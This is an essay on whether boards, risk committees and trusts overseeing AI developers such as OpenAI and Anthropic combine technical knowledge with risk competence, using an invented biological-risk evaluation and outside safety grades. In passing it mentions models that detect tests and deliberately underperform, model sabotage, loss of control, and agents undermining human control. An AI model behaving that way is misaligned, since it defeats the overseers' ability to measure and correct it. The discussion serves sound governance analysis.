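# Technical Knowledge and Risk Competence on the Boards That Oversee AI Developers

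## What an oversight body does and the two kinds of competence it needs

A board of directors is a small group that supervises a company on behalf of its owners. Shareholders usually elect the directors, who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive and approve the company's largest decisions. Many directors have other jobs and meet only a few times a year, so most of what they know about the company comes from papers its managers wrote.

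At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), some of the papers directors review are about danger, such as whether a new model could help somebody make a biological weapon or might work against the people who run it. To judge such a paper, a director has to understand the technology and know what to do about a risk that nobody can measure well. Boards are small (Anthropic's has seven seats), so it matters a lot whether a person who can do one of these things can usually do the other.

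### Boards, committees, trusts and management

A board often hands one subject, such as the accounts or executive pay, to a few of its members, who form a committee. A risk committee is one whose job is to oversee how the company finds, measures and limits its risks, whatever its official name. These are still uncommon among AI developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found board-level oversight by a risk committee at only three of twelve, though Anthropic has since set one up, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

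A trust is a legal arrangement in which trustees hold property for a purpose or for other people's benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They hold a special class of share that lets them elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, though the board can.

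Boards, committees and trusts are all oversight bodies, which supervise management but do not run the company. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for makers of the most powerful general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, usefully divides the work. Executives who lead research or products own the risks that their work creates. A different executive, who must not be responsible for research or products, monitors and assesses those risks. An audit function checks whether all this is adequate and reports to the oversight body, which oversees all of this work. Without the audit, directors depend on management's account of itself. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that auditors who report straight to the board would give it a more accurate picture of the risk, though he grants that senior managers can capture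 the auditors too.

### The decisions that reach them

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities are dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety official propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

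Releases work differently. Anthropic's staff draft a risk report every three to six months, the chief executive and the same official decide whether it is adequate and what to deploy, and the board and the trust receive it afterwards. However, the board and the trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that an agreement with California's attorney general gives this committee the formal power to halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

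At both companies, management makes the ordinary decisions, and the oversight body usually reads a finished argument and either lets it stand or objects.

An oversight body also receives reports of problems. Anthropic's board gets a quarterly update on staff reports of possible breaches of the safety framework, and is told promptly of any that the company has substantiated and that involve a material safety risk. An incident can reopen a release decision, because under the EU code a serious incident or near miss is a ground for revising the developer's justification for releasing a model.

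### Knowledge, experience, competence and independence

Technical knowledge means understanding how AI systems are built, tested and made safe. It spans several specialties. A capability researcher knows how much better a model might get with more training or better tools. A safety researcher knows how a model's behaviour under test can differ from its behaviour in use. A security specialist can say whether a thief could copy the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Judging whether a correct answer to a laboratory question would help anyone in an actual laboratory requires a biologist.

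The developers' own documents show that judging AI risks takes expertise in several subjects, and a celebrated professor of machine learning may be a layperson in some of them, such as biology. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. OpenAI says nobody can fully study the nuclear risks outside a classified setting. Anthropic reserves the option of splitting an outside review among several reviewers by subject.

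Sector experience means having worked in the industry that the body oversees, and it may not bring technical knowledge. A former head of sales at an AI company has plenty of sector experience but perhaps little technical knowledge, and the reverse may be true of a university researcher.

Risk competence is skill at identifying, estimating, limiting and escalating risk under uncertainty, and at challenging the people responsible for it. Some rules use the narrower term "risk expert" for a director whose experience in managing risk meets a set definition, though a director can qualify without having much risk competence. Boards often use a skills matrix, a table that rates each member on each competence the board needs.

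Calibration, the match between stated confidence and results, is a measurable part of risk competence. Of the things that a well-calibrated person calls 90% likely, about 90% happen. Calibration is not enough by itself, though. Someone who knows that one model in ten crosses a danger threshold, and therefore answers "10%" for every model, is perfectly calibrated, but those answers do not help distinguish the dangerous models from the rest.

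Independence is a matter of a member's position rather than skill. An independent member has no financial, employment or personal ties that would discourage them from opposing management. Anthropic treats independence separately from expertise when it picks outside reviewers. They must know how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead, and they must also have no financial interest in the company and no family or romantic ties to anyone there. Anthropic's trustees hold no shares in the company, as Anthropic (2026) noted when the economist Ben Bernanke joined them. Under the terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the chair of OpenAI's safety committee must sit only on the board of the non-profit foundation, not on that of the commercial company it controls.

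Even independent members may lack power. Anthropic's founders and its voting shareholders could together dissolve the trust, and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026) that founders and employees might do so in a fight over whether to hold back a model. This makes it harder to learn from failures, because outsiders can't easily tell why a board let a bad decision through. Its members may have failed to understand the technology, misjudged the risk, or seen the problem but been unable or unwilling to say no.

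### An invented report

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model in three weeks. Under its safety framework, stricter safeguards apply once a model can give meaningful help to a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a known biological agent. (OpenAI defines one of its risk tiers in similar terms.) Staff tested the model on 200 questions about finding the fault in a failed laboratory procedure. They decided beforehand that a score of 60% would mean the model might have crossed the threshold. It scored 48%, with a margin of error of seven points. In their report, the staff estimate a 5% chance that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend releasing it with the ordinary safeguards.

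Two people on the risk committee read it, a machine-learning researcher and a former head of an insurance company's risk department.

The researcher wants to know how hard the staff tried to draw out the model's ability, which people in the field call elicitation, and whether the model got one attempt at each question or several. The 48% score alone doesn't show how much extra attempts would help. If the model has a 48% chance on every question, three attempts would produce at least one right answer 86% of the time (1 − 0.52³), and a user who could check answers would have a far more capable assistant than the score suggests. If the model reliably solves the same 96 questions and never the others, extra attempts add nothing.

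Anthropic (2026) reports on its page of policy updates that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or letting the model reason step by step, though it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. OpenAI treats a one-time test of this kind as a lower bound on what a model can do.

The researcher would also ask whether the model failed or refused to answer because of its safety training, whether it would do better with a search engine, and whether it could tell that it was being tested and answered worse for that reason. OpenAI's lowest tier for loss of control already covers models that can recognise a test when prompted to and that may subtly underperform when told to. The researcher would ask to read a small random sample of the model's answers, which the EU code requires developers to give regulators.

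The former insurer instead starts by asking how wrong the 5% could be, and in which direction. She asks whether these staff have given such figures before and how those turned out. She also notices that the committee will see other reports like this one. If it sees eight a year, each with a true and independent 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one of the eight models has crossed the threshold is about a third (1 − 0.95⁸). The company may be unwilling to accept that risk over a year, even if 5% looks small for each report.

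Then she asks who can stop the release, on what evidence and how quickly. She asks whether the people who wrote the report gain anything from the launch date, and what would change their minds. Developers that sign the EU code must state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. She also asks who would notice if a safeguard failed in the second week, and whether the company could withdraw the model. It could if customers reach the model through the company's own servers, but not if they have downloaded the weights.

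Now leave each of them alone with the report.

The researcher sends the staff back to run the test properly. With several attempts and better prompting, the model scores 57%. Because the test is now sound and the score is still under the 60% threshold, the researcher signs. But the margin of error runs from 50% to 64%, so the model may well be over the threshold, and the committee has still not asked who could halt the release or what happens afterwards. Under its framework, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. Choosing such a rule, and holding to it three weeks before a launch, takes risk competence, which is different from knowledge of machine learning.

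The insurer, on her own, asks how wrong the estimate could be and is told seven points. She adds seven to 48, gets 55, and sees that it is under 60. But the seven points cover only the chance variation in which 200 questions the staff used. Weak elicitation lowers the score, and more questions of the same kind would not correct it. She asked the right question but could not tell that she had been given the answer to a different one. She may go on to design an excellent procedure for stopping a release and tie it to a test that was never going to trigger it.

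Neither of them would notice if the questions had little to do with making a biological agent. For that the committee needs the biologist.

Real cases are less clear than this one, because there may be no score to argue about. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model to avoid relying on those assessments alone. A director reviewing such a judgement has to weigh the views of experts who are themselves unsure.

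### Three possible answers

I made the two readers in the example one-sided on purpose, so their blind spots prove nothing about real directors. The evidence could support three views.

The first view is that technical knowledge and risk competence are one skill, because people who understand a technology deeply understand how it fails, and judging its risks is part of knowing it. If so, directors with expertise in the field should be better overseers, experts should be well calibrated about their own subject, and a company could choose its risk committee on technical distinction alone.

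Technical knowledge and risk competence may instead be separate skills. If so, expertise in a field would be a poor guide to how well someone judges risk in it, and a good risk manager could move from banking to AI and do nearly as well. A committee could then hire one person with each skill and have each review half of the report.

The remaining possibility is that the skills are separate but each depends on some of the other. The insurer needs enough statistics and machine learning to see that "seven points" did not answer her question, and the researcher needs enough understanding of risk to see that 57% is not a complete answer. If this is right, a committee of pure specialists would do worse than its qualifications suggest, and each member would need some minimum of both skills.

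Researchers can easily tell the first view from the other two by checking whether people who are strong in one skill are also strong in the other. Telling the second from the third is harder because it takes evidence about people who have one skill and almost none of the other, and boards appoint few such people. Most of the measurements come from banks, where nearly every director knows at least something about money.

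## The committees at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic chose people with very different backgrounds for their risk committees. A professor of machine learning chairs OpenAI's committee, and its newest member has spent most of his career on making AI systems safe. Anthropic's committee has two members, the chief executive of a drug company and a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors. OpenAI's chair resembles the researcher in the invented report, while Anthropic's members are closer to the insurer.

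Outsiders see too little of the results to treat this as an experiment. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company governs itself when it has to publish so little. Outsiders can see only the members' careers and ties, the powers each body has on paper, and a handful of decisions.

### How OpenAI's committee changed

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. An independent review found that trust had broken down and that concerns about AI safety had not prompted the dismissal.

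Altman sat on the new committee with three other directors, Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman (OpenAI, 2024). The chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security also had seats. After Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June, six of the ten members, including Altman, worked for the company. The committee's first task was to spend 90 days evaluating OpenAI's safety processes and then make recommendations to the full board. The committee had plenty of technical knowledge, but the members who had most of it were assessing their own and their teams' work.

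OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published that September, announced that the committee would become an independent committee of the board, as it had recommended. Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer listed as members. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed. Management would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and the committee would approve the framework OpenAI uses to judge launches. The committee and the full board could together delay a release until the committee's concerns were addressed.

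So in under four months the committee went from many specialists and little independence to more independence and one machine-learning specialist.

OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, part of its October 2025 restructuring, changed the skills its committee members need, because they can now halt a model even if it meets the thresholds in the company's own framework. Checking whether staff applied the framework correctly takes mostly technical knowledge and patience. To override it, members have to conclude that its thresholds allow too much risk, and machine learning expertise cannot settle how much risk is acceptable.

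The same restructuring turned OpenAI's commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the corporation and can appoint and remove all its directors. The committee belongs to the foundation's board, so its members answer to the foundation rather than to the company they oversee.

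In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, was joining its board and the committee. The announcement identified Kolter as chair but did not list the rest of the committee. The foundation reported no departures, and if D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are still on it, the committee has five members.

### Who at OpenAI has managed risk

Kolter and Christiano supply most of the technical knowledge. Kolter's research includes ways to get past the safeguards of language models, and a release report has to estimate how easily that can be done. Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.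 More recently he has evaluated advanced models for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, including abilities that matter to national security. Either man could ask the researcher's questions about repeated attempts, prompting and refusals without help.

Neither Kolter's nor Christiano's published career includes managing risk for a large organisation. Kolter runs a university department, and Christiano founded a non-profit research group, the Alignment Research Center. Other members have that experience. Nakasone led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, where he was responsible for high-risk operations and for secrets that foreign states wanted. Seligman was general counsel of Sony, and the top lawyer at a company of that size spends much of her time identifying risks and working out who must be told about them.

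D'Angelo is the co-founder and chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website, so his background is in technology rather than risk. He was one of the directors who voted to remove Altman in 2023, and the only one of them who stayed on the board. Willingness to oppose a chief executive is part of risk competence, and very few directors have shown it so publicly. The vote is weaker evidence of competence in AI risk, because the dispute was about trust and the attempt to remove Altman failed within a week.

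On paper, the committee has both technical knowledge and risk competence, but mostly in different people. Whether that works depends on how well Nakasone and Seligman can follow Kolter's reasoning and how well he can follow theirs, which can't be judged from their careers. No member has a background in biology, although biological weapons are one of the main dangers OpenAI's framework covers, so the committee has to rely on staff and outside advisers in that area.

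Unlike most directors, Christiano has published numerical estimates of risk, as insurers do. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply that the annual risk grows, because if the first year passes safely, the risk over the following two is about 11.5% (1 − 0.85/0.96), or roughly 6% a year. He added that the numbers express his own beliefs and don't come from a model that produces stable estimates.

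A former head of risk would approve of Christiano's habit of giving numerical estimates with a stated horizon and a caveat, but the habit isn't evidence that he is well calibrated. A year without catastrophe has a 96% chance if he is right and a 99.9% chance if the true risk is one in a thousand, so a 2027 without catastrophe would barely favour one estimate over the other. Testing his calibration would require his forecasts on many smaller questions whose answers are already known.

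He worries most about AI systems that take over AI research and speed it up very quickly, and a developer can run such systems without releasing anything. The committee's power to halt releases does not clearly cover a model that only OpenAI's own staff use. The California agreement also lets the committee require changes to safety procedures, which might cover internal use. Using the power that way would take some resolve, because the members would be slowing the company's own research and not just a product launch.

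### Anthropic's committee

The members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to a Reuters report that KSL carried in October 2026. Anthropic told prospective investors that the committee helps to oversee the safety and security of models, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). Before each release, a company team studies whether the model could assist cyberattackers, and the company may then delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use.

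Narasimhan, a physician and scientist who runs the Swiss drug company Novartis, joined the board in April 2026. To explain why, Anthropic quoted its president, Daniela Amodei, as saying that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in one of the most regulated industries, and that Anthropic thought every day about getting powerful technology to people safely and at scale.

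The comparison has considerable merit. Drug developers test a compound in stages and write down the criteria for success before each trial, just as the staff in the invented report fixed their 60% threshold in advance. Independent monitors can stop a trial that is harming patients. Most candidates fail, so the head of a drug company regularly has to end projects that have taken years and a lot of money. Narasimhan also worked on HIV, malaria and tuberculosis early in his career, so he is the closest either committee has to the biologist the invented committee lacked.

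The comparison with the drug industry is weaker at the last step. A regulator decides whether a medicine is safe enough to sell, after reading the company's data and applying criteria that both sides understand. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety official make that decision about a model. An executive from a regulated industry has learned how to satisfy a strong outside regulator, but on Anthropic's committee would have to act somewhat like one. Tests for dangerous capabilities are also far newer than clinical trials, so someone used to relying on properly run trials could easily rely too much on a model's test score.

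Liddell joined Anthropic's board in February 2026. He had been chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and a deputy White House chief of staff in President Trump's first term (Chowdhry, 2026, *Anthropic Appoints Chris Liddell To Board Of Directors*). Anthropic cited his experience where technology, governance and public policy meet. None of the jobs listed involved building or testing AI models.

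Liddell's experience could still be what a safety policy needs. Sharma, who works on international AI standards, writes that boards should have the finance chief model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, showing which computing bills continue, what the company owes its customers, and what happens to its cash and to executives' pay. If a delay would cause a financial crisis, the company can't afford to follow its own safety rule. Liddell has spent his career on financial models, and few machine-learning researchers could find the flaw in one like this.

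The answer is unclear for Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the company's share prospectus for his blog thezvi, counted about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power.

A committee of two has no majority if its members disagree, and if one misses a meeting, the other has to review the papers alone. Two other directors know more about software than Narasimhan and Liddell, the committee's members. Dario Amodei is an AI researcher, but as chief executive he can't oversee himself. Jay Kreps co-founded the data company Confluent, and Anthropic cited his expertise in data infrastructure when he joined the board, but he is not on the committee. In practice, Narasimhan and Liddell depend on Anthropic's staff and any outside reviewers the company hires for their technical questions.

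### The trust that picks the directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is one level further removed from the company's decisions. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes its aim as committing the company to safety and responsibility while still allowing profits for investors. In its own 2023 account, Anthropic expected the trustees to focus on extreme events and long-range questions, such as whether the company's leaders had good reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first. It did not expect the trust to intervene in everyday decisions.

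The membership has turned over almost completely. Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains of the original five.

| Trustee | Background | Time on the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of a global health charity | Since 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | From 2023; gone by July 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research institute | From 2023; gone by July 2026 |
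| Kanika Bahl | Head of an international development charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Head of an effective altruism organisation | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of a national security think tank | In office by July 2026 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court judge | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist, former head of the US central bank | Since July 2026 |
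| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | Since October 2026 |

One of the five seats was still empty when Kahn (2026) reported the latest appointment in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

Mowshowitz concludes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic's own descriptions partly support him. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed that October, still lists AI safety first among the four fields in which the trustees are meant to be expert. But three months earlier, when Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it described the trustees' collective experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics, without mentioning AI safety. A physicist has since joined and the lawyer has left, so AI safety is the only one of the prospectus's four fields in which no trustee has made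 a career.

The trust never had many specialists, so the criticism needs some qualification. Of the first five trustees, Christiano was the only professional AI safety researcher, and most of the others ran charities. Christiano has since left, and the stated standard has changed somewhat. In 2023 Anthropic's board wanted people with "a deep understanding of the risks, benefits, and trajectory of AI", along with thoughtfulness and strong character. In July 2026 Shah described the standard as expertise, independence and sound judgement, without specifying a subject for the expertise.

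Stubbs comes closest to being a technical reader among the current trustees. He and his colleagues showed that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which few physicists had expected, and Daniela Amodei praised him for following evidence against the prevailing view of his field. He also uses AI tools every day and has written about how to keep research reproducible when a model gives different answers to the same question. The researcher in the invented report raised a similar issue by asking whether the model had one attempt or several. This experience doesn't make Stubbs a specialist in testing models for dangerous abilities, but he would probably ask to see the spread of the scores.

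Anthropic gave its clearest reasons for preferring a wider group when it announced two other trustees. When Cuéllar joined, Anthropic (2026) said the trust's make-up reflected the effects AI will have outside technology and business, for instance on global health and international security. When Bernanke was appointed, it added the case for people who have handled a crisis. He ran the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, through the worst financial crisis in decades, after an academic career spent largely studying how banks make such crises worse.

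Bernanke's record suggests that even a field's best expert may not see its dangers coming. Hardly anyone knew more about banking panics, yet in March 2007 he told the US Congress that the trouble in subprime mortgages seemed likely to be contained. The panic arrived the following year, and he used what he knew to fight it. Risk competence includes both foreseeing disasters and managing them, and his career gives much better evidence of his ability to manage them. Foresight may matter more for a trust whose main job is to choose directors before anything goes wrong.

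Anthropic could answer Mowshowitz that trustees don't read safety evaluations, so they need to be good judges of people rather than of models. But that works only if the people they choose have the technical knowledge or can reliably get it. The trustees elect most of the board, and the board has put Narasimhan and Liddell on its committee, who, like the trustees, are not AI specialists. The trust and the committee oversee the staff who write the reports, but neither includes anyone with a career in AI safety.

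Trustees sometimes have to assess the argument themselves, because they must approve any risk report that relies heavily on the danger other companies' models already pose. To judge such a report, a trustee has to know what the other models can do, how well their safeguards hold and how comparable the tests of each are. Bernanke and Fontaine could assess the logic, but they would have to accept most of the premises on the word of the company that wants to proceed.

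### What each body can stop

OpenAI's committee can halt a model release itself, while Anthropic's only helps oversee management's decision. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate in Anthropic's arrangements for such decisions to go to the board. Dismissing the chief executive or replacing most of the board would be a slow and drastic way to stop an imminent release.

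Sharma would like investors to find out how Anthropic would settle a disagreement between management, the board and the trust, and who makes sure that the required approvals come before the launch. He also points out that outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have together held at least 10% of a defined group of voting shares for a year, and keep them throughout the case. KSL reported an expected valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so such a stake would cost around $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders' entity can also enforce the agreement, but ordinary investors would have to rely on one of them to do so.

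Buntz (2026) notes in *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control* that Narasimhan's appointment gave the trust's choices a majority of the seven board seats. Anthropic's stated reasons for the earlier choices were mostly commercial or general. It introduced Kreps as someone who had built and scaled technology companies and would help with products for business customers. When the trust chose Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Anthropic quoted Shah on his leadership, his philanthropy and his commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society. Narasimhan was the first of the trust's choices for whom Anthropic cited skill at judging dangerous technology.

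OpenAI has disclosed that its committee carried out the 90-day review in 2024 and examined the safety criteria and test results for its o1 model before the company released it. In its announcements about the committee, OpenAI mentions no release that the committee delayed, and Anthropic has described no refusal by its committee or its trust.

That silence may mean that a committee has a credible veto and rarely needs to use it because staff fix problems before the meeting, or that its members lack the nerve or the knowledge to object. Comparing the first draft of a report with the version that passed would show which, but neither company publishes its drafts.

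### Ties in a small field

Christiano has worked at OpenAI, founded a research group that studies how to align AI with human interests, helped to oversee Anthropic as a trustee, evaluated models for the US government, and now helps to oversee OpenAI. Few people have had a career like this, and his results from the expertise that a safety committee wants. Most people who can judge a frontier developer's work have worked for one, advised one or been paid to test its models.

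In 2023, TheWrap reported in *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that at least two of Anthropic's first trustees, Christiano and Robinson, had connections to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and has long taken AI risk seriously. Anthropic's leaders were also close to the movement. Replacing Christiano and Robinson with a central banker and a physicist loosened these ties but left the trust without its only AI safety researcher.

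Christiano's old job at OpenAI could affect his independence, because former employees may feel loyalty to friends who still work there. He also helped invent a training method that the industry has used widely, and inventors are not always the best judges of their inventions. But he left in 2021, and his public statement shows little sign of loyalty. In it he warns that training AI agents to collect as much reward as possible could lead them to undermine human control, and he says he does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He says his joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices. An auditor would worry more about present financial interests, such as shares kept from the earlier job. Christiano did not mention in his statement whether he has any, and neither did the foundation in its announcement.

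Christiano remains a senior adviser at the government centre, but the foundation announced that he will recuse himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. OpenAI's committee gains an expert evaluator, and the US government loses his help with the work he knows best. Because there are so few specialists, strict conflict-of-interest rules sometimes only determine which overseer lacks one.

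Kolter's position is simpler in one respect, since he sits only on the foundation's board. But he also co-founded Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models for security weaknesses and whose natural customers are the companies that build them. D'Angelo has a comparable tie, because Quora runs an app that sells access to chatbots from OpenAI and its rivals. These interests don't show that either man would be lenient toward OpenAI, but a committee should record them and have a rule for handling them before a difficult vote.

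Choosing directors from outside the field does not remove the problem either. Aprill worries that many of the OpenAI foundation's directors also sit on the board of the commercial company, and that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". This applies to a lawyer or a general as much as to a computer scientist. The foundation owns 26% of the company, so even a director who serves only on the foundation's board oversees an institution that grows richer as the company does.

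Anthropic's clearest case is Cuéllar, a lawyer who became a trustee in January 2026, with no shares in the company, and left in August to become its first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he did anything improper as a trustee. But a rule against owning shares doesn't cover a job that a trustee might be offered later. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors in consultation with the company, which leaves more room for this kind of tie than their formal independence suggests. Frazier called the selection of five people for such decisions "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

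Specialists in AI safety therefore bring more ties through past employment and shared circles, which an outsider can usually look up. Prominent generalists bring other ties, since directors who run their own companies may want to do business with the developer. Any director may hope for a job there.

### What a biography cannot show

Most of this evidence comes from the companies' own announcements of new appointments, so it is a list of successes. Narasimhan's 35 medicines are the ones that won approval. Better evidence of his judgement of risk would be which drugs he stopped, how early, and whether any he let through did harm. Similarly, Liddell's three companies and dates of service don't show whether he advised against a deal or missed a danger. Bernanke is unusual because a central banker's forecasts are public, and anyone can compare them with what happened.

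A job title also doesn't show who did the work. A chief executive or a general has staff who find the risks, and the leader's own skill may lie in choosing those people and listening to them. That skill might transfer very well to a board, or it might fail there, because a director has no department and meets the managers for a few hours at a time. Kolter's publications as a professor show that he can find a flaw in a model given months and a research group. They don't show whether he can do so as a committee member, who has perhaps a week to read a finished document after the chief executive has already promised the product to customers.

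It is also unclear from the announcements whether either kind of member has a working minimum of the other skill. Narasimhan has surely read thousands of pages of trial statistics and would probably see why a margin of error doesn't account for flaws in a test's design. It is unclear whether he would know that better prompting can change what a model is able to do. Kolter would know that. His biography includes nothing about telling a powerful person that a launch has to wait, though he may be excellent at it. Finding out would require giving them both the same report and seeing what questions they ask.

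## What outside reviewers and specialists say about developers' boards

Two non-profit organisations grade how AI developers manage risk. One scores the promises in a company's published policy, and the other collects wider evidence and gives it to a panel of experts. Neither assesses whether the directors understand AI or know how to handle risk, so their grades are not a ranking of boards.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

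In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, which studies risk management at AI companies, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one. They used 65 criteria from an earlier paper, in which some of the same researchers had adapted risk management from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries to AI.

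A practice scores 0% if the framework never mentions it and 100% if it is exemplary, with possible scores of 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90% in between. The wording "we will" scores higher than "we may". One researcher scored the governance criteria, two others reviewed all the scores for consistency, and the team published the quotations and reasoning behind each score. The weights reflect the team's own view of what matters.

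Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. The researchers call their criteria aspirational and think low scores may be natural in such a young field. They disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework. G42's framework came third but scored zero on board oversight.

Only one of the 65 criteria concerns a board committee. To earn marks, a framework has to describe a specific board-level body that oversees risk decisions. A risk committee is ideal, an audit committee is acceptable, and the framework should at least mention an active role for the board. This criterion is half of the oversight score, which is a fifth of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total, so even an excellent committee would add at most 2.5 percentage points to a company's total.

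OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, both scored 90%. Anthropic scored 25%, because its board approved changes to the policy and received reports but had no designated risk committee. Microsoft and Magic, a smaller developer, scored 10%, and the other seven companies scored zero. The researchers counted Anthropic among three companies with oversight by a board risk committee, but only the other two companies' frameworks mentioned one. Naver's framework is vague about who makes the final decision, which it gives to "the board (or the risk management committee)".

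### What a score of 90% leaves out

The criterion doesn't cover who sits on the committee. A committee of biologists, security specialists and former risk managers would earn the same mark as one with no relevant expertise. The criterion doesn't require independence either. OpenAI's framework could have scored just as well if it had described the original 2024 committee, which included Sam Altman and five of his employees, instead of the one chaired by Zico Kolter.

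SaferAI has no expertise requirement for directors, but its researchers did look for expertise elsewhere in the frameworks. They expect sufficient risk expertise from the committee that advises management and from the people who challenge management's decisions. In its framework, a company should also state what expertise it takes to test a model for dangers nobody has thought of yet, and why its team has that expertise. If outsiders check the safeguards, the company should explain how it chooses them, what they must know and what guarantees their independence.

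The team acknowledges a version of this problem. Its scores measure whether a company has made a commitment rather than the quality of that commitment. The researchers give the example of a company that promises outside audits and then hires auditors who lack expertise or independence. A company can also promise board oversight and then appoint directors who lack expertise or independence.

Naver's results show that the committee score can mean little by itself. Its overall score was 10%, the second lowest of the twelve. It scored 10% for reporting risks to senior managers and the board, and zero for both risk tracking and internal audit. Going by the framework, Naver's committee may have final authority over decisions about which it would receive very little information. Anthropic had the opposite pattern, scoring 75% for reporting and 25% for the committee, so its directors received the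 reports but no group of directors had the job of studying them closely.

A company's actual practice may be better or worse than its documents suggest. It can have a capable committee that it never mentions in its framework, or it can break its promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the documentation of test results it had committed to share.

The score is still useful as a first check. A zero means the company has not told the public, in the document meant for that purpose, which directors are responsible for dangerous models, so an investor or regulator can ask. A 90% means only that there is a committee to examine, starting with its members.

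### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a broader scope. The institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes an edition about every six months. The July 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Seven reviewers gave letter grades in the areas they knew best and weighted the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades and kept each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much a company's board counted towards its result.

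The governance and accountability grades are weak evidence about boards, because three of the four indicators in this area are about whistleblowing. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-minus and Meta a D-plus, while xAI failed. The fourth indicator is about whether a company's legal form and ownership would let it put safety ahead of profit. The reviewers received a description of the Long-Term Benefit Trust for Anthropic, a history of the restructuring for OpenAI, and the words "for-profit company" for Meta.

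Anthropic's higher grade therefore isn't evidence that its directors are better at their job than OpenAI's. OpenAI's grade partly reflects a reviewer's view that the company's treatment of whistleblowers did not match its policy. That matters to directors because staff who report problems are one of their few sources of information outside management, but it concerns the company's conduct rather than what its directors know.

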